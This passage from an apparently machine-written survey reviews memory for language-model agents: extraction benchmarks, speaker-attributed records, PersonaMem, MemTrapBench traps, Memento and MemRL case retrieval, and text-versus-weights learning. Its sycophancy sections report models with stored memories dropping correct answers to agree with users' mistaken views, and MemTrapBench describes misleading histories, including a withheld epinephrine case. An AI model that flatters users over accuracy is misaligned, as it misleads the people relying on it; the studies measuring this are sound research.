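Systems published since HaluMem show that extraction can improve a great deal. *MemReader* (2026) reports storing 96.6% of the expected facts and making 94.6% of the updates correctly on the same conversations. But MemOS still gave more correct answers, so after a certain point storing facts more accurately doesn't help unless search or reasoning improves too. *TRUSTMEM* (2026) checks each change before saving it, but still stored only 56.7% of the expected facts and omitted 48.6% of the updates.

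### Fields that would prevent the false deadline

A better record of the exchange would be "Ana proposed Friday as the deadline for the team's report; Ben rejected it; no date agreed", with links to both messages. Its fields do different jobs:

| Field | Value | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Ana | Presenting her suggestion as the team's view | Almost nothing in a chat, where each message has an author; a recording needs speaker recognition |
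| Person or group concerned | The whole team | Treating Friday as Ana's personal deadline | A judgement by the model, which may be wrong |
| Source messages | Ana's message and Ben's reply | Losing the evidence for a correction | Storage for the original text and time to reread it |
| Status | Proposal, rejected | Stating that the deadline is Friday | Another judgement, which the model must revise as people reply |

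Only the status field prevents the error directly. Adding just the speaker's name could still leave "Ana said the deadline is Friday" in memory. A link to only Ana's message would show that she asked a question, but not that Ben refused. Status can also depend on authority. If Ana manages the project, her next message might overrule Ben, so the model would need to know their roles.

SpeakerMem-R1 stores the speaker separately from the person being spoken about. For "Alice believes that Bob has agreed", it stores Alice as the source and Bob as the person the record is about. It also marks whether a record concerns one person or the group, and links each record to its supporting messages. When something changes, it adds a new version of the record and keeps the old one.

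These fields don't guarantee better answers. On GroupMemBench, SpeakerMem-R1 scored 3.3 points higher than BM25 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (47.9%) but 3.5 points lower with GPT-5.6-luna (42.7%). On another benchmark, whose shorter group chats fit in the prompt, GPT-5.6-luna answered 71.3% of questions correctly when given the full history and 64.4% with SpeakerMem-R1.

The speaker field should contain an account number or another unique label, because names repeat and a graph could merge two men called Sam. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) put ten LoCoMo conversations into one store, where some speakers shared a name with someone in another conversation. For questions about those speakers, 54.3% of prompts contained a fact from another speaker's conversation. Filtering by the speaker's conversation partner reduced this to 30.1% without losing relevant facts.

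### The measured value of keeping the source

Zheng and colleagues found that removing either the original messages or the structured records from SpeakerMem-R1 lowered accuracy on all three group benchmarks. This shows that the original wording helps, though they removed the messages themselves and not just the links to them.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Lossy to Verified*, tested a memory that uses such links to reduce how much the model reads. It searches short summaries first and opens the original conversation only if a program classifies the summaries as insufficient. With this memory, the model answered 85.1% of LoCoMo questions correctly, compared with 87.3% when it always used the original conversations. The memory cut the text the model read by 54.1% and the response time by 60.7%. In most applications, these savings seem to justify losing about two points of accuracy.

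It could fail on Ana's deadline. "The deadline is Friday" looks like a complete answer to "When is the report due?", so the program may not open the original messages. The agent should check the source of any fact that people will act on, such as a deadline or payment, even when the summary seems clear.

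## Accurate personal memories that help or harm an answer: PersonaMem and MemTrapBench

A memory can be correct, current and about the right person and still make an answer worse. Suppose an assistant has recorded that Nadia is a vegetarian. This helps when she asks for a restaurant but is irrelevant when she asks for help with a spreadsheet. If she asks whether the body absorbs iron better from meat than from spinach, the memory might bias the model toward the answer she would prefer.

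PersonaMem-v2 contains questions that a model can answer well only if it knows the user, while MemTrapBench contains questions that a model could answer well without knowing anything about the user. Memory helps on the first benchmark and hurts on the second, largely because of how the researchers chose the questions. Experiments that change only the form of the memory give better evidence of its effects, and they suggest that a stored profile often makes a model too ready to agree with its user.

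### Preferences that users reveal without stating them

People usually reveal their preferences to a chatbot indirectly, for example by asking it to polish an email that mentions a favourite dish. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around such hints. It contains 1,000 invented users with more than 20,000 preferences in total, most of which come up only in short conversations about something else. Some preferences change later, and others belong to a different person whose message the user has pasted into the chat.

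After this history, the user makes an ordinary request. In the multiple-choice version, all four answers are reasonable but only one suits this user. In the open-ended version, three copies of GPT-5-Chat judge whether the reply reflects the preference. The researchers removed faulty questions, including those a model could answer correctly without the history, and kept about 30% of the drafts.

| Model and what it read | Multiple choice | Open answers |
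|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat, full history | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B trained for the task, full history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained for the task, short memory | 55.2% | 60.7% |

Guessing would give 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so GPT-5-Chat got something from the history, but it still missed more than half of the preferences. Finding the hints in a long text doesn't seem to be the main difficulty, because cutting the history from 128,000 to 32,000 tokens, by removing unrelated conversations about code and maths, made no significant difference to the OpenAI models tested.

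These models seem to rely partly on stereotypes. They were right 48.9% of the time when a preference fitted the stereotype of someone with the user's background, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype. When they had to separate another person's preferences from the user's own, accuracy fell to 17.5%.

The short memory in the last row works like a profile that the model keeps rewriting. The program divides the history into chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. After each chunk C, the model f rewrites its memory M, which can hold at most 2,048 tokens:

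M(i) = f(C(i), M(i − 1)).

After the last chunk, T, the model answers the question q from the memory alone:

answer = f(M(T), q).

Training rewards a good final answer and gives every earlier rewriting step the same credit. The model therefore has to learn to predict what will matter before it sees the question. One of its memories linked a user's liking for spring walks and photography with a mild pollen allergy.

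The small model was trained on 18,000 questions of the same kind about other users, while GPT-5-Chat was not. A fairer comparison is between the two trained versions of Qwen3-4B, where the short memory did better than the full history by 1.4 points on multiple choice and 4.7 on open answers. Repeated rewriting ruined an agent's lessons in the grid-puzzle experiments but did no visible harm here, perhaps because training had rewarded the model for keeping useful details.

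The short memory also cuts the text the model reads for each answer to one-sixteenth, although the model has to read the whole history once to write that memory. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare the short memory with an existing memory system such as Mem0 or Zep.

The benchmark's successor, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), covers several online platforms and also tests whether agents avoid using personal information when it would be out of place. The strongest agents solved only slightly more than half of the benchmark.

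### What consumer assistants keep about a user

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry information about a user from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that these services store preferences and facts as short texts. System prompts extracted by outsiders suggest that the services usually put a fixed set of these texts into the prompt at the start of each conversation. ChatGPT could add to its memories at any turn, while Claude did so at the end of a session. This account comes from outside researchers in early 2026, and the products may have changed since.

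Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that Gemini could also use a person's web search history, and that Meta's assistant used Facebook and Instagram activity. They add that developers can't access commercial memory features through the programming interfaces, so most experiments use imitations or separate memory products.

A claim in a profile can outlast the conversation it came from, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, so someone who deletes a conversation should also check the saved memories.

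If a service puts the same memories into every prompt, the model itself has to filter out the irrelevant ones, such as Nadia's diet when she asks about her spreadsheet.

### Four ways to mislead a model with its own history

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrapBench*, wrote 1,050 conversations that each lead up to a question the model could answer on its own. (The web-agent benchmark in *The Compliance Trap* (2026) has the same name but is a different test.) They divide the traps into two types. In reasoning fixation, the model keeps to an earlier way of working that no longer fits. It has three forms:

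- **The task has changed (350 conversations).** The user once demanded a strict XML template for a production system. Now the user wants a battery voltage as a plain number for a quick local check, and the model returns the full template.
- **The method has changed (350).** The user sets puzzles that combine four numbers to make 24, and basic arithmetic solves them all. The next puzzle, with 4, 1, 1 and 1, needs a factorial: 4! × 1 × 1 × 1 = 24. The model tries only basic arithmetic.
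- **The user has attacked a correct answer (150).** The model recommends epinephrine for a severe allergic reaction, and the user abuses it because this child has a rare condition that makes the drug dangerous. Later the model withholds epinephrine from a different, healthy child who needs it.

The second type, belief distortion, has 200 conversations. The history contains a false rule, for example that "teratogenic effects" means healthy flexibility in development, when such effects harm a fetus. The user then asks whether a drug with teratogenic effects is reassuring. A memory of this conversation accurately records what someone said, but its content is false, so only reasoning fixation shows how a true memory can do harm.

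Wang and colleagues compared answers produced with no memory, with the full history and with four memory systems. GPT-5.2 scored each answer for correctness, format, relevance and efficiency. The first five columns of figures are for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, and the last gives the average for Qwen3-30B.

| Memory | Changed task | Changed method | Attacked answer | False rule | Gemini average | Qwen average |
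|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 95.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Full history | 47.0 | 44.4 | 69.4 | 81.9 | 60.7 | 71.0 |
| LightMem | 73.2 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 69.2 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| MemOS | 57.5 | 50.0 | 79.0 | 56.2 | 60.7 | 64.9 |
| SimpleMem | 47.6 | 46.7 | 66.5 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| EverMemOS | 74.7 | 54.2 | 86.1 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 66.5 |

Both models scored at least 10 points lower on average with every kind of memory than with none. On the false rules, Gemini did better with the full history than with any memory system. Some of these rules applied only inside a game or simulation, and the memory systems may have stored them without that condition.

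Three scores look doubtful because each is identical for Gemini and Qwen to two decimal places. These are the scores of LightMem and MemOS on false rules and of EverMemOS on attacked answers. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

### Why memory was bound to lose

Memory could hardly improve the answers in MemTrapBench, because a model could answer each question without it. The researchers also wrote each history to mislead, and they kept cases in which a model noticed that the situation was different but still failed. An ideal system that ignored the misleading history would score about the same as a model without memory. Every system scored lower, but this is little evidence of whether memory is worth having, and Wang and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test.

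In the controls, a history did little or no harm by itself, so the damage came from particular things in it. On one set of changed-task questions, the model scored 92.3% without memory, 94.4% with a history that had no trap, and 31.1% with the trap. In cases like the epinephrine one, removing the abuse but keeping the medical facts raised correctness from 66.4% to 91.1%.

The fall from 92.3% to 31.1% exaggerates how many answers were wrong, because correct answers in the wrong format also lost marks. When the same answers were marked on correctness alone, scores fell from 97% to 45% with GPT-5.2 as the judge and from 100% to 70% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The traps reduced correctness under both judges, but the size of the drop differed considerably, at 52 and 30 percentage points.

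For an ordinary user, the value of memory depends on how often each kind of question comes up:

net effect = (share of questions that need memory × gain) − (share that are traps × loss).

In an invented case, memory raises the score by 25 points on the 10% of questions that need it and lowers it by 14 points on the 2% that are traps. The net gain is 2.5 − 0.28, or about 2.2 points. If traps made up 20% of questions, memory would do slightly more harm than good. PersonaMem-v2 and MemTrapBench give a rough idea of the gain and the loss, but neither measures what share of questions need memory or are traps.

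### Agreeing with the user

A model is sycophantic when it puts agreement with its user ahead of accuracy. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems make this worse. The researchers, who work at Writer, which sells AI products, took 598 questions with agreed answers on science, medicine and morals. For each question, they had language models write a short conversation in which a user expresses a mistaken view. A model then answered the question in a new prompt that included the whole conversation, what a memory system had kept of it, or neither.

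This design separates the effect of a stored memory from the effect of the conversation it came from. The table shows the share of GPT-5.2's originally correct answers that changed to the user's mistaken one.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Morals |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
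| Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On science and medicine, the increase from the full conversation to Mem0 is only about eight answers out of 350. On moral questions it is very large, even though Mem0 supplied an average of just 47 tokens. Although a user's values may reasonably affect a model's answer to a moral question, the researchers drew these questions from stories on which people had largely agreed, and the users' views favoured the action most people considered wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern, with 1.6% for the full conversation and 40.2% for Mem0.

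Bensal and colleagues then varied the text and its presentation separately. On moral questions, the rate was 31.2% with extracted memories under a prompt that introduced them as memories. It was 21.4% with the original conversation under the same prompt, and 12.6% with the conversation under a minimal prompt. So extracting memories and presenting text as a memory each raised the rate.

Extraction often keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's objection. When the assistant in the conversation criticised the mistaken view instead of supporting it, the rate with Zep fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, while the rate with Mem0 barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9% only when the user also accepted the correction.

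Memories of correct views had the opposite effect. With Mem0 or MemOS, models corrected about 87% of the moral answers they had got wrong without memory, although the estimate is imprecise because there were few such answers. The models evidently relied heavily on whatever the memory contained.

### Profiles built from real conversations

The conversations in that study were synthetic, and each memory concerned the question the model had to answer. Jain and colleagues tested a more ordinary situation. Over two weeks, 38 students each sent a chatbot about 90 everyday queries. The researchers condensed each student's conversation into a profile, then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

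| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with the full conversation | Change with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the five models, a profile had a much larger effect than the far longer conversation it came from. But only the prompt with the profile included an instruction to personalise the answer. The researchers acknowledge that this instruction may explain much of the difference.

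Length or unrelated text can raise the rate by itself. Synthetic conversations with nothing about the student raised it by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The student's real conversation raised it by about as much for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini.

A profile does not always make a model more agreeable, as GPT-5.1's results show. The slightly newer GPT-5.2 still gave in to the user on many of the moral questions in the other study, perhaps because the memories in that study contained the user's opinion on the exact question being asked.

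Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain political topics, this time with only the full conversation as context. The explanations moved closer to a student's own views only when the model could infer those views. A profile that records someone's politics would make them easier to infer, but the researchers didn't test profiles on this task.

### Personal facts in unrelated questions

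A model can also mention or act on a fact that has nothing to do with the question. PersistBench has 200 tests of this over-personalisation and 200 of sycophancy, each with 4 to 16 memories in the prompt. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for over-personalisation and 97% for sycophancy.

These rates come from questions found by a program that generated sets of memories with a question, measured how badly three models failed, and repeatedly varied the sets that caused the worst failures. Pulipaka and colleagues then checked the best candidates on three other models, so the failures aren't peculiar to the models used in the search. But because the search selected for failures, the 97% rate doesn't show how often assistants flatter their users in ordinary conversations. A baseline also matters, because models can be sycophantic without any memory. On the factual questions in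 *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash was sycophantic 24.3% of the time without memory and 52.3% of the time with a memory that pointed to a wrong answer.

Another 100 questions in PersistBench require the model to use its memories. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on over-personalisation and sycophancy, but Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant memories. Results on the three sets of questions were only weakly related, so a developer should test whether a model uses memories when it should and ignores them otherwise.

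### Deciding whether a memory applies

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to identify the task from the latest message alone and keep only the earlier context that clearly bears on it, as Wang and colleagues do in a prompt called AdaptiveMem. On 200 of their trap questions, the prompt raised Gemini's score by 11.3 to 14.9 points, depending on the memory system, and Qwen's by 2.5 to 4.2. Scores on LongMemEval, where the model needs its memory, stayed the same or rose slightly. However, the prompt describes the four kinds of trap in the benchmark, so it may work less well on others.

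Changing what the system stores seems to work better than a warning. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and measured the share of correct moral answers that switched to the user's view. They also checked recall on a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo.

| Version of Mem0 | Switched moral answers | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
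| Also storing what the assistant said | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replaced by summaries of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The third version relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that Mem0 would read them. The store then often recorded both the mistake and its correction as the user's. The summaries kept the two speakers apart, but the program couldn't update them, so they would probably start to contradict one another over a long history. A record such as "Nadia believes this; the assistant disagreed, for this reason" would avoid both problems, but the study didn't test one.

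Another approach, used in *CreaMem* (Sun, Que and colleagues, 2026), is to store memories about private life, work and interests separately and have a model choose which stores to search. This improved recall on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but those tests don't measure over-personalisation. Separating memories wouldn't have helped with the number puzzles, where the misleading memories and the new question belong to the same area. Strict separation would also be risky, because an allergy filed under private life matters when someone plans a work dinner. MedGraph shows safety facts with every question for this reason.

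A program could also answer twice, once with the memory and once without, and compare the results. Jain and colleagues suggest a check of this kind. The answer to a factual question shouldn't depend on who asks it, so a difference would be a warning sign, but memory is meant to change a restaurant recommendation. Generating a second answer to each question may be worthwhile for medical questions but probably not for everyday ones.

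### Asking the user

When an assistant can't tell whether a memory applies, it could ask. Suppose it thinks that the memory applies with probability p. If it follows the more likely option, it will be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. Asking is worthwhile if

min(p, 1 − p) × cost of a mistake > cost of the interruption.

If the assistant is 80% sure that the user still wants XML, it should guess. It will be wrong one time in five, but the user can then correct it with one more message, which is about as much trouble as answering a question. If a drug might cause an allergic reaction, the assistant should ask even when the chance of a mistake is only 2%.

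Neither MemTrapBench nor *Recalling Too Well* tested this remedy, and it would not solve every problem they found. A model stuck on basic arithmetic would not detect a reason to ask. A user with a mistaken belief would confirm it, so the assistant has to check the facts instead. Jain and colleagues propose that assistants show which memories they used for each answer. Nadia could then see that her diet had influenced the answer about iron, and ask again without that memory.

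## Learning from stored cases instead of retraining: Memento

An agent can keep all its records and learn to ignore the unhelpful ones, rather than deleting those that lead to poor results. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a web research agent that works this way. Its backbone models never change, and it improves by collecting past cases and learning which of them to retrieve.

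Memento scored well above several agents with retrained models, but those agents used a much smaller model, so the result is weak evidence for memory. Fairer comparisons from 2025 and 2026 gave mixed results. Learned text did better than training in one and worse in two, and combining them did best in the only study that compared all three options.

### Solving a new task from old ones

Case-based reasoning is a classical AI method that solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar past problem. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) lists its four usual steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution to fit, and retain the result as a new case.

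Memento uses two language models. GPT-4.1 plans by splitting a question into smaller tasks, and o4-mini (or o3 on one benchmark) carries them out with tools such as web search, a page reader and a code interpreter. Afterwards, the program stores the original question, the final plan and whether the answer was right. It keeps every case, including failures. For a new question, it shows the planner a few of these cases, usually four.

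Formally, each case is c = (s, a, r). The state s is the task, the action a is the plan, and the reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The case bank M holds all the cases. The probability that the agent chooses plan a for task s is

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c),

where the sum runs over every case c in the bank. The retrieval policy μ gives the probability of retrieving case c. The term p is the probability that the language model writes plan a after reading the task and the case, which covers both reuse and revision. Retraining the backbone would change p. Memento changes only M, by adding cases, and μ, by learning from results.

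### An example with three cases

To choose well, the agent needs an estimate of how useful each case is for the task at hand, which Zhou and colleagues write as Q(s, c). Their training goal rewards success and also some variety in retrieval, so that the agent goes on trying different cases. The best policy for that goal is

μ(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c) / α) / Σ exp(Q(s, c′) / α).

The sum runs over all cases c′ in the bank, and the temperature α sets how much variety counts.

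In an invented example, a user asks how many people live in the town where a film's director was born. The case bank holds three plans for similar questions, and the temperature is 0.2.

| Stored plan | Value Q | exp(Q / 0.2) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the director, then the birthplace, then the population | 0.9 | 90.0 | 0.81 |
| Put the whole question into a search engine | 0.6 | 20.1 | 0.18 |
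| Read only the film's own page | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.01 |

The figures in the third column add up to about 112, and each probability is one case's share of that total. If the values are accurate chances of success, this policy succeeds about 83% of the time, compared with 90% if it always retrieved the best case. The policy gives up those seven percentage points to test other cases, because the values may be wrong. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be about 0.46, 0.34 and 0.21, and the agent would often use a poor case.

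### How the agent learns a case's value

In the general model, a case's value also includes rewards from later steps, which makes it hard to learn. Memento uses cases only for planning and treats each plan as one choice with one result. The value is then simply the chance of success on task s when the planner has seen case c. A small neural network with two layers estimates it. After each result, training adjusts the network to reduce the error

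L = −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q).

If the network predicted a 0.6 probability of success, the error is 0.51 if the agent succeeded and 0.92 if it failed. If the network predicted 0.1 and the agent succeeded, the error is 2.30, so confident mistakes cause the largest corrections.

Memento retrieves the cases with the highest values rather than drawing them at random with the probabilities above. With a limit of four, all three plans in the example would enter the prompt, and their values would affect which cases are retrieved only if the bank held more than four. A good case with a low estimate may also never be retrieved again. The bandit in Anti-Persistence avoided this by returning to neglected options.

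Memento leaves its backbone models unchanged, hence the paper's subtitle, "Fine-tuning LLM Agents without Fine-tuning LLMs", but it does train the network that retrieves cases. A simpler version trains nothing and retrieves the cases whose task embeddings are closest to that of the current task.

### What the cases added

Zhou and colleagues tested the system with and without its main parts on three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-level academic questions, SimpleQA has 4,330 short factual questions, and the DeepResearcher collection has 3,197 general-knowledge questions drawn from seven datasets. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the reference answer, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

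| Version | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | DeepResearcher collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone, no tools | 8.7 | 21.5 | 62.8 |
| Executor with tools | 15.8 | 84.8 | 60.7 |
| Planner and tools, no cases | 17.4 | 89.7 | 72.2 |
| Full Memento | 24.4 | 95.0 | 80.4 |

Memento's stored cases added between 5.3 and 8.2 points. In another test on the DeepResearcher collection, a single case gave most of the benefit. Accuracy was 72.2% with no cases, 77.9% with one, 78.5% with four and 78.1% with 32.

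The best evidence comes from a test on unfamiliar questions. Zhou and colleagues filled the case bank from four of the seven sets and tested the agent on the other three, whose questions differ in style and subject. Cases improved the scores by 4.7 to 9.6 points. The bank held no cases from the test sets, so the agent probably gained from reusable plans rather than remembered answers. All the tasks were general-knowledge questions, so the test doesn't show whether research cases would help with tasks such as programming.

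The evidence that Memento keeps improving as cases accumulate is much weaker. Over five rounds on the DeepResearcher collection, accuracy with learned retrieval rose from 80.5% to 85.4%. Without any cases, it rose from 78.7% to 84.5%, a slightly larger gain, so something other than the case bank must explain most of the rise. The scores may, for instance, count a question as solved once the agent has answered it correctly in any round. Learned retrieval also beat plain similarity search by only 0.6 points in both the first and last rounds, so learning the values made little difference here.

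On GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that need several tools, Memento ranked first on the public validation set in June 2025 with 87.88%. The published percentages fit a set of 165 questions, so it led the next agent, Alita, by one question. For that score, Memento had three attempts at each question, while its case bank filled up with earlier attempts and their outcomes. With one attempt, the same pair of models scored 70.9%. On the private test set, where Memento could use only cases from the validation set, it scored 79.4% and ranked fourth.

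Zhou and colleagues give one figure for each condition, so it isn't clear how much the gains vary between runs. Stocker ran a small test with a case memory for data science and the open model Gemma 4 31B, using four random seeds on each of two Kaggle competitions. In one competition, accuracy with cases averaged 0.8147, compared with 0.8098 without, and varied much less between runs. In the other, the agent improved more without cases because it explored a wider range of solutions. Four runs are too few to be conclusive, but it is plausible that case memory can hold an agent back in this way, since an agent that keeps returning to old solutions has fewer chances to find a better one.

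### Why the retrained rivals don't isolate memory

On the DeepResearcher collection, Memento scored 80.4%, and the best retrained agent, also called DeepResearcher, scored 60.5%. The retrained agents used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Memento used o4-mini, which scored 62.8% even without tools, a planner or cases, more than the best retrained agent. When Zhou and colleagues removed the cases from Memento, its lead fell from 19.9 points to 11.7.

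Zhou and colleagues took the rivals' scores from an earlier paper rather than rerunning those agents with Memento's search engines, page reader and code interpreter, so the tools differed too. The data were more comparable, because the test on unfamiliar questions follows the earlier paper's division between training and test sets.

Changing the underlying model can affect accuracy as much as adding cases. When o3 replaced GPT-4.1 as the planner on GAIA, accuracy on the first attempt fell from 70.9% to 63.0%, because o3 often skipped the plan or wrote one that was too long. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would need to compare two agents with the same model, tools and training questions, one that stores its runs and one that is retrained on them.

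### MemRL: a running score for each record

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, developed a simpler way to learn which memories help. Each record contains a task, a summary of what the agent did, and a number Q for how useful the record has been. After each use, the program moves this number part of the way towards the new reward:

Q(new) = Q(old) + η × (r − Q(old)).

If η is 0.2, for example, a record with a value of 0.5 rises to 0.6 after a success that scores 1. No neural network needs training, but the value belongs to the record alone, whereas Memento estimates it separately for each new task. MemRL compensates by searching in two stages. It first collects records of similar tasks and then ranks them by

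score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × Q,

after putting both terms on a common scale. The best setting in the tests was λ = 0.5. With similarity alone, the program couldn't tell useful records from useless ones about the same kind of task, and with too much weight on Q, it favoured records that had little to do with the new task.

The agents repeated the same five sets of tasks for ten rounds. The sets covered programming, operating systems, databases, household tasks and Humanity's Last Exam. Zhang and colleagues also froze the memory and tested it on new tasks from the first four sets. The columns therefore cover different tasks and are best read separately.

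| Memory | Solved in the last round | Solved at least once in ten tries | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 74.3% | 70.9% |
| Similarity search | 67.9% | 69.9% | 76.5% |
| MemP | 73.6% | 76.0% | 76.6% |
| MemRL | 77.2% | 79.8% | 79.4% |

On new tasks, most of the gain came from having a memory at all. Similarity search added 5.6 points, and learned values added another 2.9. The agent solved more tasks at least once in ten separate attempts without memory than in ten rounds with similarity search, probably because retrieving the same records made its attempts too alike.

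Memory also helps less when tasks have little in common. On Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions vary widely, an agent that learned only from its own earlier attempts at the same question solved 61.0% of the questions at least once, while MemRL solved 60.6%.

The results from Zhang and colleagues favour learned retrieval over ordinary retrieval. Every method they tested left the underlying language model unchanged, so the results don't show whether either kind of retrieval works better than retraining.

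### Text against weights on similar models

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most closely matched comparison of learned text and retraining, because it uses the same small model, Qwen3 8B, for both. GEPA runs a system on a few tasks, then has a language model read the logs and feedback and rewrite the instructions. If the new instructions do better on those tasks, the program keeps them as a candidate. It develops several candidates at once, favouring those that do best on particular tasks, so that one promising version doesn't crowd out the others.

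The rival method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model tries each training task several times, and the program compares each attempt's reward r with the average for its group:

advantage = (r − average) / standard deviation.

If two attempts out of five succeed, each success gets about +1.2 and each failure about −0.8. Training then changes the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. GEPA did better than GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. One likely reason is that the model can learn what went wrong from a log or a compiler's error message, while a reward measures only how well it did. GEPA produces instructions rather than stored cases, so the result supports learning through text more than it supports retrieval.

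*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses the same group comparison to write lessons. The model summarises five attempts at a problem, explains why some succeeded, and then adds, deletes or changes lessons in a shared list, which is included in later prompts. The tests used problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and let the models run code. All scores are percentages.

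| Model | Learning method | Learning cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | – | 29.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Lessons | $4 | 33.5 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | – | 29.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Retraining (ReTool) | $10,000 | 67.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Retraining (AFM) | $10,000 | 66.7 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | None | – | 80.0 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Lessons | $18 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

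The two Qwen models allow a fairer comparison of lessons and retraining than DeepSeek does, because they are the same size and had similar starting scores. Lessons added about 4 to 6 points, and retraining added 26 to 37. The models come from different generations, and the retrained ones learned from thousands of problems instead of 100, but a gap this large suggests that retraining works better for mathematical skill. Cai and colleagues emphasise that DeepSeek with lessons beats the retrained models at a tiny fraction of the cost, but DeepSeek has 671 billion parameters and was already ahead without lessons.

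Each AIME score averages 32 attempts per problem, which removes much of the luck in single answers. But each competition has only 30 problems, and the tables show no repeats of the learning process. The web search results are even less certain. On a sample of 51 questions, QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 27.5% to 25.5% when it was given lessons. Cai and colleagues suggest that the method needs a more capable model, but the difference is only one question.

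### When weights remembered facts better than text

In *Route to Remember*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that weights can do better than an outside memory even for personal facts, which seem well suited to outside storage. They used one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the long version of HaluMem. For each of eight users, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the model.

After every session, the model practises answering questions about the user without any history. A second copy of the original model has the user's recent records in its prompt and rates each word of the answer. Training then moves the adapter's probabilities closer to those of the copy with the records. In symbols, it minimises

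Σ KL( p₀(next word | q, M, y) ‖ p(next word | q, y) ),

where q is the question, M the records, y the answer so far, p₀ the original model and p the model with the adapter. KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers to 1,438 questions, with three of the six question types and the overall score.

| Memory | Basic facts | Changed facts | False premises | Overall |
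|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, with search | 33.8 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 47.8 |
| Text, extracted records in the prompt | 50.2 | 18.1 | 69.7 | 51.9 |
| Weights, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.0 | 3.2 | 53.3 | 36.9 |
| Weights, trained as described above | 54.3 | 29.8 | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Weights, checked against text | 59.2 | 35.1 | 66.1 | 66.1 |

The adapter beat text search by 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 9.4 to 14.8) and scored higher for every user. This is better evidence than a single average because it shows how much the result varies between users. But the lead on changed facts is only about three questions out of 94.

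The comparison may still favour storing facts in weights, because Fang and colleagues trained the adapter on questions in the same format as the test, including some with false premises and some about facts the user had never mentioned. The text systems had no such training. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did worse than every text system, so training on the test format can't by itself explain the adapter's result. The training method evidently matters a great deal, and a poor result from ordinary fine-tuning doesn't show that weights are unsuitable for storing facts.

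### What each kind of learning forgets

Retraining can damage skills that the new training doesn't exercise. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-32B answered 31.9% of web search questions correctly before ReTool's mathematical training and 18.3% after it. Retraining doesn't always have this effect. MiroThinker, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for web tasks, did better at mathematics than Qwen3-32B without that training, scoring 43.5% and 36.8% on the two AIME sets compared with 29.1% and 19.5%. The baseline had its extended reasoning turned off, which may explain some of the difference.

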